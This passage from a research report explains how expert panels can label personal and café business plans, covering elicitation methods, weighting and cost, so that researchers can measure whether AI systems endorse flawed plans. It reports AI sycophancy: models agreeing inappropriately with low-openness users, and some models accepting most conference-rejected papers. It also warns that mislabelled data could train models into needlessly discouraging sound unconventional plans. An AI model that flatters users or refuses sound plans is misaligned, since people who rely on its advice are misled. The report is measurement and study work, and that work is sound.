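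Paul starts from a standard account of rational choice, in which a person estimates how good each possible outcome would be, weights that value by the outcome's probability and picks the option with the highest total. She then uses Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary sees red, she doesn't know what seeing it is like, and so, Paul says, she can't know how good or bad it will be for her. A childless person is in the same position about parenthood, and can't do the calculation without a value for that outcome. Cautious rules such as "choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad" don't help, because applying them also requires knowing how bad the outcomes are.

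Having a child may also change a person's core preferences. Someone who now puts friends first may come to put family first, and it is unclear which preferences should be used to judge the plan.

A few years alone in a foreign country with a manuscript might similarly be unlike anything the nurse has known, and might change what she cares about. If Paul is right, she can't rationally base a decision to go on how she imagines it. But Paul applies the argument to both options, so a person who stays childless because of how she imagines parenthood is no more rational than one who has a child for that reason. An expert who tells the nurse to stay because she would hate living abroad relies on the same kind of guess, so the argument gives a panel no reason to favour staying.

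Several philosophers reply that people can know more in advance than Paul allows. Dougherty and colleagues distinguish knowing what an experience is like from knowing how good it is. They imagine a fairground closet that offers an experience almost nobody has had before entering. Thousands of visitors have tried it, and all valued it greatly. A newcomer, Mary, has excellent reason to go in, though she has no idea what will happen to her. People who have never been tortured also know enough to avoid it. Dougherty and colleagues add that almost any decision might lead to some new experience, so Paul's argument would rule out nearly all rational choice.

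Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, argues that what an experience feels like depends on facts a person can learn beforehand and on what that person is like. The nurse can find out how many hours a day novelists spend alone, and she already knows how she copes with solitude.

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, treats a person's future values as one more uncertain fact. If 70% of a large random sample of people like him greatly value being parents, he can reasonably assume a 70% chance that he would too. Paul objects that a choice based on other people's reports isn't authentic, meaning it doesn't come from the chooser's own point of view. Pettigrew answers that he consults the reports to find out about himself. If he learned that the people in the sample differed from him in every other respect, he would stop relying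 on their reports.

This last condition is hard to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of this problem from the philosopher Moss. Half of the people who go through childbirth might call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural would, so a woman who doesn't know which group she belongs to doesn't know her own chances. Experts who have seen retired couples thrive abroad on two pensions should be careful about applying that experience to a single woman of 45 who is spending her savings.

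On the whole, these replies leave room for experts to forecast how the nurse is likely to feel, provided that they know of people reasonably like her. They don't settle what to do if her values change. Pettigrew proposes that she give a weight to her present values and a weight to her future ones, then add them up. Suppose that she now rates going abroad 8 out of 10 and staying 4. If she goes, she will come to miss her family and rate her life there only 2, while if she stays her values won't change. With a weight *w* on her present values, going is better when

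8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) > 4,

that is, when *w* is more than one third.

Experts might help her foresee the drop from 8 to 2, but no expertise determines what *w* should be, and Pettigrew is unsure too. If people give little weight to future values that differ from their present ones, they may turn down parenthood only because they aren't parents yet. Paul objects that the method treats a person's future self like a stranger whose interests need balancing, and that ratings made before and after the person's values change may not be comparable. When the verdict depends on *w*, the panel should label the plan "depends on values".

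Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. On this view, the nurse could rationally go abroad out of curiosity. *Choosing to be changed* objects that this ignores moral reasons and the commitments that make up a person's identity. However curious the nurse is, she still has reason to consider her father's hospital appointments.

The philosopher Ullmann-Margalit gives more practical advice, which is to make a large change smaller and easier to undo, as couples do when they live together before they marry. The nurse could take three months of unpaid leave and rent a room abroad before she resigns. Experts could therefore object to her means, because a trial would serve the same goals at less risk. The objection fails if a trial would defeat her purpose, for example because she has tried writing during leave before and knows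 she needs a clean break.

Experts should also tolerate vague goals. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can rationally work towards something whose value they only partly grasp, as beginners do when they try to learn to appreciate wine. A nurse who plans to become a novelist hasn't necessarily made a mistake if she can't yet explain what she wants from it.

### How professionals rate personal advice

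In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked professionals to judge advice on personal problems. They took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post they collected the top-rated comment, another highly rated comment, and replies by the AI models GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 professionals worked as teachers, recruiters, therapists or personal trainers, or in similar jobs. The researchers call them experts but concede that the word may not strictly apply.

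Each rater read two posts and the four replies to each, without knowing who had written the replies. They scored each reply on six statements, including whether the advice was likely to be effective and whether it seemed more concerned with pleasing the person than with being objective. They also ranked the replies by overall quality and, separately, by long-term benefit. On average they preferred the AI models' advice to the best Reddit comments, and this preference was stronger in the ranking by long-term benefit.

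Each reply received about six ratings, but the main results are averages, which don't show whether raters of the same reply agreed. A follow-up gives an indirect hint about whether they did. Kumar and colleagues had asked the expert raters to name one thing they would change in each reply. They had an AI model revise 25 of the top Reddit comments to meet those requests, and revise the same comments again using only its own judgement. A new group of 49 raters ranked the versions that followed the experts' requests last of four options, behind the AI model's own revisions.

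Perhaps one professional wants changes that another would not value. But the AI model's own revisions were also far longer, averaging 317 words against 120, and the raters may have preferred more advice.

Expert approval also doesn't rule out flattery. In a smaller check, three of the researchers rated replies to 20 newer posts. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more inclined than the top Reddit comments to put pleasing ahead of objectivity (5.0 against 3.5 out of 7), but were more willing to seek advice from it again (6.3 against 4.7). This is one reason to ask a panel for specific objections as well as an overall opinion.

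The study is a limited guide to labelling plans. Its raters judged replies and were never asked whether anyone's plan was sound. The people who posted also broadly agreed that they wanted more self-discipline. Professionals who agree about how to reach that goal could still disagree sharply about a nurse's plan to give up her salary to write a novel.

### How SycoDrift labels a user's claims

SycoDrift, a test set by Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta, comes closer to the scheme described here. It contains 3,298 messages from invented users, each written to get an AI system to agree with a doubtful claim. Every message has labels for the claim's validity, the stakes, and the user's openness to disagreement.

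The full scheme for validity has seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, unverifiable, and based on religion or values. The nurse's belief that her visa lasts three years would be invalid. "Living abroad makes people more creative" might be unsupported or contested, depending on the evidence. "A novel is worth more than a pension" would be a matter of values, and under the guidelines an AI system should engage with such a claim respectfully without validating or challenging it. An unverifiable claim about a user's own life gets a further mark if the belief would worry a mental health professional, such as a conviction that every publisher is plotting against the user.

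Labels for stakes cover mistakes in both directions. The nurse may lose her savings if an AI system wrongly endorses her plan, or give up a book she could have written if it wrongly discourages her. A panel could usefully record both possible losses, because experts who think only about her savings will tend to label the plan "flawed".

A user's openness to objections doesn't affect whether their plan is sound, but it helps explain an AI system's answer. A nurse who writes "I've already resigned, so don't try to talk me out of it" has low openness. Across 14 AI models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found inappropriate agreement in 34% of replies to users with low openness, compared with 14% of replies to users with high openness.

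SycoDrift reports high agreement among three annotators who judged whether each of 299 replies from AI systems agreed inappropriately with the user (kappa between pairs ranged from 0.81 to 0.94). Kappa was calculated after the annotators discussed the cases on which they had differed, so it overstates how far they would have agreed independently. It also doesn't show whether people would agree that a claim is invalid rather than merely contested, because those labels came from the AI model that wrote SycoDrift's messages.

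Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that their method suits claims that someone can check and doesn't extend to questions of advice, taste or values. One of their examples is borderline. A user plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency, dismisses an AI system's concern, and asks only for help finding a good interest rate. The researchers classify a reply as sycophantic if it praises the user's homework and suggests lenders. They want the AI system to accept that the decision is the user's but raise again the danger of borrowing to buy something so volatile. For nearly anyone, that danger is a sound objection to the means, but whether the user could bear the loss is partly a question of values, which the claim labels can't answer.

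SycoDrift is therefore a better model for labelling the parts of the nurse's plan than for labelling the whole plan. It also contains no valid claims, so it can't identify an AI system that objects to everything. A test of advice about plans also needs sound plans, including some that most experts would never choose for themselves.

### The effect on measured endorsement

Suppose researchers collect 100 personal plans. Forty contain a serious error of fact, forecast or means. The other 60 are sound given their planners' goals, but 20 of them are unconventional, like a corrected version of the nurse's plan. Two AI systems each endorse 10 of the 40 plans with errors. System A also endorses 18 of the 20 unconventional plans because it evaluates them by the planners' values, while system B endorses none.

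| What the experts label flawed | Plans labelled flawed | System A endorses | System B endorses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious errors, and nothing else | 40 | 10 (25%) | 10 (25%) |
| Serious errors and unconventional goals | 60 | 28 (47%) | 10 (17%) |
| Only half of the serious errors | 20 | 2 (10%) | 2 (10%) |

With correct labels, the two systems do equally badly on flawed plans, but system B also discourages 20 people with sound plans. If the experts label unconventional goals as flaws, system A appears almost three times as likely to endorse a flawed plan, and researchers would call it more sycophantic. Training AI systems to score well against those labels would teach them to discourage people from living unusual lives.

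The last row shows the opposite mistake. Here the experts try so hard to respect people's values that they excuse half of the errors as personal choices. For example, "I can live on very little" sounds like a description of someone's character, but it is also a factual claim about expenses such as rent. Such wording may affect the judgments of AI systems as well as experts, so the table is based on the assumption that eight of each system's 10 bad endorsements are of excused plans. The measured rate drops to 10%, although neither system's advice has improved. If the experts excused every error, they would label no plans flawed, and the rate could not be measured.

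Marking each objection separately lets researchers check for both mistakes without assembling a new panel. They can calculate the endorsement rate with and without counting value objections as flaws. For system A the two rates are 47% and 25%, so 22 points of its apparent excess come from the experts' own preferences. Someone outside the panel can find excused errors by reading the objections marked "value" and picking out any that contain a claim that can be looked up, such as one about rent or visas.

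## How should a panel be chosen and questioned?

Suppose researchers want to label 100 plans for cafés and other small food businesses. They have rewritten the plans in neutral wording and put each planner's goals and savings at the top. They now have to recruit experts, decide what to ask them, and turn their answers into labels.

### Recruiting twelve experts

A café plan raises questions about leases, accounts, menus and location, and few people can answer all of them well. The researchers might recruit five people who have run cafés, three accountants, two lawyers who handle commercial leases and two bank lenders. The five should include some whose cafés failed, because owners whose cafés survived may underestimate how easily others fail.

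A mixed panel will probably agree less than a panel of twelve accountants, but the accountants may all overlook the same problem. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) explains that people with different information tend to make different errors, which partly cancel when researchers average their answers. Groups of five to twelve typically judge better than individuals, and larger groups add little. Age, experience and reputation among colleagues rarely identify the person who will judge best, so there is little point in paying extra for well-known experts.

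A minimum standard still makes sense. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* required experts to have some experience and had them rate only ideas based on patents they could confidently interpret. Likewise, a lease lawyer on the café panel should be free not to rate the menu.

### Test questions and Cooke's classical model

Credentials are a poor guide to judgment, so researchers can test candidates with questions from the candidates' own field. Good test questions require judgment more than memory, and have answers that the researchers can obtain but the experts don't know. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, consider predictions the best kind. For example, just before the city publishes the percentage of new cafés that closed within two years, the experts could estimate that figure. If the answer is already public, a researcher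 should be present, in person or on a call, while the experts answer.

Roger Cooke, a risk analyst formerly at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to turn the answers into weights, known as the classical model. For each question, an expert gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one, and a 95% chance of falling below the highest. The three numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values in the long run. If *p* stands for these expected shares and *s* for the shares observed over *M* questions, the mismatch is

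*D* = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*).

The expert's calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. Researchers approximate it as the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*MD*.

An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide ranges, so Cooke's model also has an information score, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the share of the whole scale that each interval covers. Narrower ranges generally score higher. An expert's weight is proportional to

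calibration × information.

Suppose an accountant and a café owner each answer ten questions about percentages, and each always gives ranges of the same width. The correct answers that fall outside their ranges are split equally between above and below, and those that fall inside are split equally between the two sides of the middle number.

| | Typical answer | True values inside the range | Calibration | Information | Product |
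|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 30, 50, 70 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Café owner | 40, 50, 60 | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 |

The owner's ranges are half as wide as the accountant's but miss the true value far too often, so the accountant gets more than 99% of the weight. Researchers often give no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff, and they choose the cutoff that gives the combined panel the best score.

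Many real experts resemble the café owner. Hanea and Nane collected the scores of 322 experts from professional studies, and 73% had a calibration score below 0.05, a common threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Fewer than 7% of the experts' combined judgments scored that low, even counting panels that gave every expert the same weight.

### Are the weights better than equal weights?

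Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 33 studies, on subjects such as ice sheets and invasive carp. Cooke's weights gave a better combined score in 32 of them. That comparison favours Cooke's weights, because they were tested on the same questions used to set them. The researchers therefore also set the weights with 80% of each study's questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. Cooke's weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

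On the questions held back for testing, the weighted panels were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but their answers were about twice as informative. Their advantage came from giving narrower ranges, which matter to an engineer deciding how high to build a dam but matter less to a panel that only has to judge whether a plan is sound or flawed.

The weights also seem to improve single best guesses. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared two methods with a plain average of the experts' medians. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved predictions by 29%. Using Cooke's weights instead improved them by 58%.

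Earlier tests were less favourable. Colson and Cooke describe one in which the weights did better in nine of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance, and two analyses by another team that reached opposite conclusions. These tests removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Cooke objects that this method is biased against his model, because removing a question an expert did badly on gives that expert more weight in predicting its answer.

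Other critics doubt that researchers can measure stable differences between experts well enough to justify any weights. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replies that two of these critics, Bolger and Rowe, ignored extensive public data on how experts had performed. The data favour the weights on average, but Cooke and other supporters of the model produced much of the analysis. Hemming and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the method, conclude from their case study that it can improve judgments but that nobody can be sure in advance that it will.

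For the café panel, the bigger problem is that researchers developed and tested the method mainly on quantities such as temperatures and percentages. Hanea and Nane note that the version for yes-or-no questions has seldom been used and needs many more test questions. Even for quantities, they recommend at least 15 test questions. If one expert answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and another answers 70% correctly, the better expert will fail to score higher about 29% of the time on a 20-question test, and still about 6% of the time on a 100-question test.

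Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, tried Cooke's weights on yes-or-no forecasts of world events from a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The weights improved one group's forecasts slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant, even though the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them. The researchers also put the previous year's best forecasters in a separate group. That group did better than the others, but the difference was not significant in the year they report in detail.

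Test questions are therefore more useful to the café researchers for screening and training experts than for weighting their judgments. The researchers can use them to exclude any candidate who does very badly and to show the others how often their ranges missed the correct answer. Giving the remaining experts equal weight is then safer than weighting them by their test scores.

### What the form asks

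The researchers then design a form. For each plan, it could ask an expert to:

1. mark which parts of the plan they can judge, and leave the rest blank;
2. score each of those parts from 1 to 5;
3. write down every objection and mark it as a matter of fact, forecast, means or value;
4. estimate the probability that the plan contains an error serious enough that the planner should not go ahead without changing it;
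5. imagine that the café has closed after a year, write down the likeliest reason, and revise the probability if this brings a new problem to mind.

Step 1 lets experts leave a question blank because people who have to answer will often guess. Suppose two lawyers see a dangerous clause in a lease and put the chance of a serious error at 90%. The other ten experts don't understand the lease and write 50%. The average is 57%, which makes a serious error look only slightly more likely than not. If the ten had left the question blank, the average would have been 90%.

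A label based on only two people's ratings is unreliable, however, so the researchers should require a minimum number of ratings and record why experts abstained. An expert might abstain because the plan is outside their field or because it leaves out something they need, such as the rent, and only the second reason reflects on the plan. Similarly, the PBIG-DATA rubric's scores for need and market size include a separate zero for products that businesses wouldn't buy, so that "doesn't apply" isn't counted as "weak". That shows abstention is practical when experts rate business ideas, but not that it makes their ratings more accurate.

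Scoring the parts of a plan before the whole should prevent one striking feature, such as a lovely site, from deciding the other scores. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Dan Lovallo recommend this order, which they call the Mediating Assessments Protocol. An organisation lists the important aspects of a decision in advance, has people assess each one separately, and forms an overall view only at the end. Kahneman said in an interview carried by NZ Herald that the purpose is to "delay intuition". The interview mentions investing in a start-up as one possible use.

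Support for the protocol comes mainly from research on hiring, where structured interviews work better than unstructured ones. The evidence on business plans is less encouraging, since the Nigerian judges scored each plan on ten criteria and their totals did not predict which firms would succeed. Separate scores may be more useful for finding out why experts disagree. Researchers shouldn't just average them into a verdict, because a plan with nine scores of 5 and a 1 for a ruinous lease would average 4.6 even though the lease is reason enough to reject it.

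Written objections let other people check a verdict if they are specific. Anyone can check "flawed: the rent rises by 40% in year two and the forecast ignores it" against the plan, but "flawed: too risky" gives them nothing to look up. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that people who gave more distinct reasons also made more accurate predictions on average. Its 25 participants predicted whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. But giving more weight to people with more reasons did not produce especially accurate group predictions, so the café researchers should use the reasons to check labels, not to weight experts.

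A probability contains more information than a yes or no, because an expert who is 55% sure of a flaw and one who is 95% sure would both tick "flawed". Researchers must ask for the probability that the plan has a serious error, not the probability that the café will survive. The forecasters in the tournament gave a lowest and a highest probability before their best estimate, so that the best estimate wouldn't anchor the other two. This may help people think more carefully, though Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues say it needs more research. Researchers can check a panel's calibration only if they already know which plans have errors, whereas tournament organisers can check forecasters' calibration once the events are over.

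Step 5 is a premortem, a technique popularised by Gary Klein. Asking why a café closed, instead of whether it might, makes it easier to think of specific problems and more acceptable to mention them. The closest practice in the forecasting research is "consider the opposite", in which a group discusses why an event may or may not happen. It was one part of a longer procedure, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

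A premortem could also make experts too negative. It is easy to invent a reason for a plan to fail, and an expert who has just done so may call a sound plan flawed. To test for this, the researchers could give the premortem (step 5) to a random half of the panel for each plan. If it mainly raises the probability for plans with errors that others can confirm, it is helping. If it raises the probability by the same amount for every plan, it is probably just making the experts more negative.

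### Comparing plans in pairs

Instead of scoring plans one at a time, experts could read two and say which is better. A strict expert and a lenient one may then give the same answer, even if they would never give the same score. A common statistical model gives each plan a strength, *a* or *b*, and assumes that experts prefer plan A to plan B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

If experts prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C three times out of four, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C nine times out of ten. Researchers can therefore rank 100 plans without comparing all 4,950 pairs. Ten comparisons per plan, or 500 in total, are enough for a rough ranking.

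A ranking doesn't show where the sound plans begin. The best of 100 bad plans is still bad, so experts would also have to label some plans at different points in the ranking as sound or unsound. Comparisons make even less sense for personal plans, because people have different goals. If experts are asked whether a nurse's plan to write a novel is better than a man's plan to retire early, they may answer by saying which life they would prefer.

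The case for comparing business plans in pairs is mostly theoretical. PBIG-DATA offers a little indirect support, since its experts agreed somewhat more on which ideas were in the better half than on exact scores. For the café panel, paired comparisons would be most useful as a follow-up for plans near the cutoff, which the experts will already have read.

### Discussion and a second rating

The experts should rate each plan alone before they see anyone else's answers. Otherwise the first confident opinion may anchor the rest.

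After that, letting the experts exchange some views could help. In the Delphi method, a facilitator collects anonymous answers, shows them to the group and asks everyone to answer again, sometimes over several rounds. The answers often move closer together, but they don't necessarily become more accurate. Hanea, McBride and colleagues argue that experts need to see each other's reasons as well as their numbers.

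The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a discussion among the experts. Each expert first researches the question and gives a private estimate with reasons. The experts then see everyone's estimates and discuss the differences, while a facilitator keeps the conversation going. Finally, each expert gives a second private estimate, and the researchers combine these mathematically. The experts don't have to agree with the group or defend their final estimates in front of a forceful colleague.

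The lease example shows why this might help. If one lawyer puts the chance of a serious error at 95% and the other eleven experts each say 20%, the average is 26% and the plan passes as sound. Once the lawyer quotes the clause that makes the planner personally liable for ten years' rent, most of the others will probably change their minds. If the lawyer has misread the clause, the second lawyer can say so.

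In the tournament, most forecasters who changed their estimates after discussion moved towards the correct answer. No comparison group gave two estimates without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from considering the question a second time. Forecasters who commented more and shared more material were also more accurate, but this may be because conscientious people both contribute more and forecast better.

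Evidence from a setting closer to business plans is weaker. A study of grant panels for early-stage technologies from small businesses found that discussion moved panel members towards consensus, and that technical experts changed their ratings least. Sharing information did not improve predictions of commercial success. Predictions were slightly better where consensus grew, but this doesn't show that pressing a panel to agree would help, because members may find it easier to agree about technologies whose prospects are clearer.

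Discussion is most promising when an expert has found something the others can check. When experts disagree about how many customers will come, they may persuade each other without learning anything. Researchers should keep the ratings from before and after discussion, so they can see which plans changed labels and why. They should calculate reliability from the earlier ratings, because discussion makes the ratings more alike.

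### From twelve ratings to one label

Suppose seven experts put the chance of a serious error at 55% and five put it at 5%. A majority vote labels the plan flawed, seven to five. The average is 34%, so with a cutoff of 50% the plan would be labeled sound. The average reflects how unsure the seven were, while a vote treats them as if they were certain. But a few experts who always write 0% or 100% can have too much influence on the average, which is another reason to give experts feedback on test questions first.

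Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues compared 21 ways of combining probabilities, including some that give more weight to people who stated narrow ranges, wrote long comments or were willing to change their minds. The plain average and the median were often among the worst, but the differences were small. On the data about social science findings, all the methods had Brier scores between 0.11 and 0.15. One of the best methods moves the average away from 50%, so that 60% becomes about 77%. This improves accuracy when the average is usually on the correct side of 50%, as it was in their data, and reduces it when it isn't.

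The café researchers don't need that adjustment to produce labels, because it moves 60% and 40% further apart but never moves a plan across 50%. They can use the plain average of the second ratings. They should fix the cutoff before they see any advice from the AI system. Otherwise they could choose, even unintentionally, the cutoff that makes the system look most or least sycophantic.

The average still hides that the experts split into groups of seven and five. Their written reasons may show that the seven noticed a problem the five missed, in which case the plan should go back for discussion. Or the groups may differ about how much risk the planner should take. If she hasn't said how much risk she will accept, the right label is "depends on values".

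*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges* argues that a single pooled label is a fragile target when experts have different but consistent standards. Researchers can respond by calculating, for each expert, how often the AI system endorses plans that expert labeled flawed. If the twelve rates lie between 45% and 55%, pooling makes little difference. If they range from 25% to 70%, the researchers should publish that range along with the pooled figure.

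### What the panel costs

If twelve experts spend 40 minutes on each of 100 plans, the ratings take 800 hours, or about 67 hours per expert. At $75 an hour, that costs $60,000. Discussing a plan and rating it again might take each expert another 15 minutes, which would add 300 hours if they did it for every plan.

In a cheaper design, four experts first rate each plan, and the other eight then rate only the 30 plans closest to the cutoff. The table compares the options under the same assumptions as the earlier table of wrong labels, including an ICC of 0.25 for a single expert.

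| Design | Hours | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Four experts on every plan | 267 | 23% |
| About 6.4 experts per plan, spread evenly | 427 | 19% |
| Four on every plan, eight more on the closest 30 | 427 | 17% |
| Twelve on every plan | 800 | 15% |

Concentrating on the borderline plans gives most of the benefit of the full panel for a little over half the hours. Discussing only those 30 plans would add 90 hours instead of 300. The first four experts must come from different professions, though, or a plan with a bad lease could pass without a lawyer seeing it. The researchers could also have both lawyers spend ten minutes checking each lease, which would take 33 hours and wouldn't depend on anyone's ability to predict success.

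Some of the savings could pay for more plans. If an AI system endorses half of 50 flawed plans, the margin of error from sample size alone is about 14 percentage points either way, and with 100 flawed plans it falls to about 10. But more plans won't correct mistaken labels, so a researcher who doubts the panel should spend the money on checking objections first.

Before paying for a panel, the researchers should try the form on one or two people from the trade. This may show that people read its terms differently, for example if one takes "serious error" to mean bankruptcy and another takes it to mean a bad month. Anyone who tries the form can't then join the panel.

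### What a published dataset should disclose

Other researchers can judge the labels only if they know how the panel worked. A dataset should describe how the researchers found the experts, how much each was paid, and whether any had a financial interest in the results. It should include the exact form the experts filled out, the plans as they saw them, and the rule that turned ratings into labels. Hanea and Nane recommend publishing the test questions too.

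The most valuable data to release are each expert's ratings from before and after discussion, under a code instead of a name. They should come with the written objections and the blanks. With these, another team can apply a different cutoff, leave out the lenders, or check whether one strict accountant produced most of the "flawed" labels. Researchers can't always release this data. PBIG-DATA's scores for language processing and computer science are public, but releasing its materials chemistry scores depends on a contract with a private company. Planners may also object to strangers reading about their savings, so researchers need their permission before the panel starts.

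A new dataset should also state whether the experts used AI systems. An accountant with 100 plans to read may ask a chatbot for a summary or even a verdict. If the chatbot rates plans too highly, that bias will enter the labels, and an AI system with the same bias will seem to agree with the experts. Researchers can forbid such help, but they should also ask the experts afterwards, without penalty, whether they used it and for which plans.

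## Do AI systems endorse plans more readily than experts do?

Once a panel has labelled the 100 café plans, researchers could show the same plans to an AI system, ask whether each planner should go ahead, and count how often it endorses the flawed ones. None of the closest studies does this. Some compare AI systems with experts, but on research papers or risk reports rather than users' plans. Others test AI advice to users, but compare it with what people on the internet said. Most of the evidence suggests that AI systems are more generous than people, though how much more depends heavily on the system and on how researchers ask the question.

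### Agreement about which plans are better

An AI system can rank plans exactly as experts do and still endorse too many of them. Suppose a panel scores five café plans 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and an AI system scores them 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95. The scores correlate perfectly, but if a plan needs 60 to count as sound, the panel passes two and the AI system passes four.

The best-known comparison with investors covers only rankings. Csaszar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a model that was already old when they published in 2024, the 138 plans from their startup competition and the rubric the investor judges had used. The model's scores, averaged over three runs, had a correlation of 0.52 with the judges' average scores. The correlation held for plans submitted after the model's training data ended, so it was probably not just a result of the training data including information about those startups.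 The correlation was highest for the financials (0.57) and lowest for how innovative the business was (0.21).

Before comparing GPT-3.5's scores with the investors' scores, the researchers standardised each set to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. This removes any difference in generosity. If GPT-3.5 had scored every plan 20 points higher than it did, the correlation would still have been 0.52.

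Disagreement among the judges limits how high the 0.52 correlation could have been. With about four judges per plan and an ICC of 0.25, the judges' average has a reliability of about 0.57, so an AI system that perfectly predicted the view of a very large panel would correlate only about 0.75 (√0.57) with that average. Dividing 0.52 by 0.75 gives an estimated correlation of 0.69 between GPT-3.5 and a very large panel. If the scores follow a normal distribution, GPT-3.5 would put 74% of plans in the same half as that panel would, compared with 67% for one investor and 77% for the average of four.

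Csaszar and colleagues also report an ICC of 0.51 between GPT-3.5 and the judges' average, and contrast it with the 0.25 between individual judges. This comparison overstates the AI system's advantage, because averages are more reliable than single scores. One extra investor's scores should correlate about 0.38 with the average of four colleagues (√0.25 × 0.75), and the average of a second panel of four should correlate about 0.57. GPT-3.5 still agreed with the panel more closely than a typical investor would, but by less than the difference between the two ICCs.

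These estimates assume that 0.25 describes a single judge. If it describes the average of four judges, the ceiling falls to 0.50, which GPT-3.5 had already reached. Its observed 0.52 is slightly higher, but with only 138 plans the difference could easily be chance.

*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* is a newer paper that compares AI with business experts, but it too looks at how closely AI scores match experts' scores. AI systems generated the product ideas, so no user was hoping to hear that their own idea was good.

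### Ratings of research ideas

Testing whether AI systems are more generous than experts requires comparing their scores or verdicts directly. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) did this for research ideas in *GUIDE*, using 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference whose reviewers rate papers from 1 to 10. AI systems read a summary of each paper and some related work, then wrote an assessment, which a small separate program turned into a rating.

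The averages and standard deviations in the table come from the study. The last two columns are estimates that assume a normal distribution.

| | Average rating | Standard deviation | Rated 6 or higher | Rated 7 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.13 | 1.21 | 24% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.04 | 0.44 | 54% | 1% |
| QwQ-32B | 6.17 | 0.51 | 63% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 0.32 | 90% | 3% |

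The AI systems' ratings averaged about one point higher than the reviewers' but varied much less. If the cutoff for an endorsement is a rating of 6, GPT-4o-mini gives endorsements almost four times as often as the reviewers do, but if the cutoff is 7, it gives them less often. A higher average rating therefore doesn't guarantee a higher endorsement rate, and researchers can make an AI system look lenient or strict by changing the cutoff.

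The AI systems also had less information than the reviewers. A summary may leave out a weak experiment that would have lowered the rating, just as a short description of a planned café may leave out the terms of the lease.

Liu and colleagues avoided both problems in a second comparison, in which an AI reviewing program read each paper in full and decided whether to accept it. They ran the program with three models. The accuracy and acceptance rates they report are enough to calculate how often each model accepted papers that the conference had accepted and papers that it had rejected.

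| Model | Accepted, all papers | Accepted, of those the conference accepted | Accepted, of those the conference rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 91% | 83% |
| QwQ-32B | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 17% | 16% | 18% |

The conference accepted 32% of these papers. DeepSeek-R1 accepted most of the papers the conference had rejected, which is the kind of error people worry about in an adviser. QwQ-32B was equally likely to accept a paper whether or not the conference had, so its verdicts did not help predict the conference's decisions. GPT-4.1-nano's verdicts were no more useful for predicting them, but it accepted a smaller share of the papers than the conference did.

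GPT-4o-mini gave the highest ratings in the first comparison. But in the reviewing program, with its default settings, it tended to reject everything, and the researchers replaced it with GPT-4.1-nano. The same model can be very generous or very harsh depending on its instructions, so researchers who report that "AI is lenient" need to name the model and give the exact question.

Conference decisions are also an imperfect standard. A selective conference rejects some reasonable papers, whereas a panel could call all of 100 café plans sound. Reviewers disagree too. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment at another conference in which two committees judged the same papers, and put human accuracy at 73.4%. Rejecting every paper in their own test set would have been right 68% of the time.

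### Ratings of risk reports

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) found a smaller gap with newer models. Wang, Wang and colleagues had five AI systems explain why some kinds of merchant, such as telemarketers, are riskier for a payment company than others, such as grocery stores. Each system then scored all five explanations out of ten, repeating every evaluation ten times. A panel of 26 people from the payments industry scored the same explanations on the same rubric, without knowing which system had written which.

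The AI systems' scores were on average 0.46 points higher than the experts'. The experts were already fairly generous, with averages between 7.73 and 8.88, which left limited room for higher scores.

The gap varied widely between AI systems. When scoring their own explanations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.14 points above the experts and Grok 4 was 1.03 above, while GPT-5.1 was almost level with them. Hiding the names of the AI systems reduced the overall gap only slightly, to 0.43 points. The study covered only five explanations, so it can't show how well these differences would generalize to other texts, let alone to business plans.

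Nobody in this experiment was asking for approval, so the AI systems' generous ratings can't be flattery of a user. The same is true of their generous ratings of research papers. An AI system that scores everything slightly too high could endorse too many café plans without being sycophantic.

### Advice to users and the verdicts of crowds

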